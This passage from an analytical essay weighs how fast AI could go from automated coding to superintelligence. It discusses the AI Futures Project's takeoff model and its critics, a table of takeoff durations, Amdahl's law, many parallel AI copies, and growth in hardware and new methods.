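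The model also includes growth in computing power, so it can produce a fairly fast takeoff without a self-sustaining loop in software. Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from automated coding to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The model's figures were 26% and 43%, which Lifland raised mainly because AI might also speed up hardware production and the wider economy, effects the model leaves out. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, he gave a median of two years but an 80th percentile of about ten.

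The latest published version of the model, from August, makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement can have its full effect. They acknowledge in a footnote that they left out this delay until recently and may have missed others like it. Halstead allows for this in a quarter of his simulations by setting a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that matches top experts in nearly everything.

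Other evidence made the group more confident of a fast takeoff. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves after seeing an evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in the evaluation's preliminary results. This is directly relevant to Lambert's doubts, but the evaluation used tasks with checkable answers, the narrow kind that Lambert expects AI to do well.

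The group also compares AI 2027 with actual events. By August, progress was about 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. At 75% of the predicted pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would last sixteen months. In February, when the measured pace was 65%, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They added that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it further, before counting any help from AI.

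AI Futures Project's dates for the start of takeoff have moved a good deal. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, the group published even earlier dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with its new forecast for AI that can do all AI research, and puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows and no government slows them down.

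The model is less reliable than its detail suggests. It has 33 parameters, and changing one of them could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The August version depends less on this parameter because it also uses company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. The part about takeoff has less evidence behind it. Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI's research taste improves, and Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates.

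### When a small gain is enough

Modest self-improvement implies a slow takeoff only if the gain is small compared with the progress still needed to reach superintelligence. The table shows how long takeoff would last, under the earlier example's assumptions, if it required one, four or eight years' worth of progress.

| Progress required | 10-fold gain over 4 years | 10-fold gain in 4 months | 10,000-fold gain over 4 years | 10,000-fold gain in 4 months |
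|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year's worth | 16 months | 3 months | 8 months | 1 month |
| 4 years' worth | 6 years | 6 years | 2.7 years | 4 months |
| 8 years' worth | 14 years | 14 years | 8 years | 8 years |

If superintelligence requires eight years' worth of progress, the speed of the software gain makes no difference, because most of the time is spent waiting for hardware. But if it requires only one year's worth, the speed matters a great deal, and a tenfold gain can produce a three-month takeoff.

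Nobody knows the true distance, but it can be roughly estimated. The AI Futures Project counts a system as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over a typical professional. Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a millionfold increase in effective compute would put AI ahead of top experts by about three times their lead over a median expert. If AI's lead grows evenly with each tenfold increase, reaching twice the experts' lead would take about four years' worth of progress. On that estimate, a takeoff with a tenfold software gain would last about six years, and the argument's conclusion would hold. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and the two sources don't define the leads in exactly the same way.

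Small improvements in AI can also speed up research a lot. If AI does 90% of the work and people do the rest at their old speed, then by Amdahl's law research becomes at most ten times as fast. If a slightly better model can do 99%, the maximum rises to a hundred times. Both figures would be lower if experiments were scarce, but the last few skills AI gains could still speed up research more than all the earlier ones.

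Some important thresholds may also come before superintelligence. Lifland suggested on AXRP that a company or government might at some point become able to take over the world if it chose to. That could happen partway through a takeoff that was slow by every measure in this table.

### Many fast copies

*From AGI to ASI* describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, only one of which is recursive self-improvement. Another is a large collective of AI systems. The report describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, so many cooperating copies could qualify even if none of them was much cleverer than a human expert.

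If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, someone who can run one copy of a system today could then run ten billion, more than one for every person alive. The report estimates that even if spending on chips stopped growing, the cost of running a given AI workload would fall by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

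Running more copies of an AI speeds up research less than making it think faster. By Davidson and Houlden's formula for research progress, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. More researchers duplicate one another's work, whereas a faster researcher can finish a chain of reasoning sooner.

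A limit on parallel work could make the number of copies matter even less. In Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, growth depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If a project has room for only a thousand researchers, a company that can already run a million copies gains nothing from a million more. It would still gain from making the thousand faster, unless they were already waiting for experiments.

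Outside research, the number of copies probably matters more, because a million copies can serve a million customers or run a million machines without coordinating. The AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040 includes an international agreement to pause AI at the level of top human experts. In the summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, even though AI is only about as capable as the best people. The scenario isn't evidence, but it illustrates how the world could change quickly even if the best single system improves slowly.

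Paul Christiano is known for an earlier argument that takeoff would be slow, but in lectures summarised in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that capabilities would probably improve much faster within a year or two. He also said that there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. His prediction of faster progress relies on self-improvement, but once such agents exist, their numbers would add to the effect.

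### More hardware and new methods

*From AGI to ASI* also considers scaling, which means training larger systems with more computing power. If hardware kept getting cheaper by a factor of 1.5 a year and spending kept growing by a factor of 2.5, computing power would grow a thousandfold in a little over five years. With the software unchanged, that would still provide three years' worth of progress. If spending stopped growing, the same increase would take 17 years. The argument for a slow takeoff therefore depends on spending growth slowing down, as well as on software having little room left to improve.

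Spending will probably slow if AI brings in too little money, but a system that could do most human work would give investors a strong reason to keep building. AI could also help build the factories. Halstead thinks takeoffs of five years or more would be quite unlikely after accounting for automated hardware research. In the twenty-year scenario, the same mechanism takes much longer, because robot production has to reach the size of the car industry before it can double every year.

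The remaining route is a new paradigm, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which people could find even if today's AI contributed little. How quickly it led to superintelligence would depend partly on how many chips already existed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if countries agreed to delay self-improvement and the agreement later collapsed, developers might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as at the start of the agreement, so progress would be even faster. The same would be true if modest self-improvement caused the delay. A breakthrough after ten slow years could use the chips built in the meantime, and might produce a more abrupt takeoff than the same breakthrough today.
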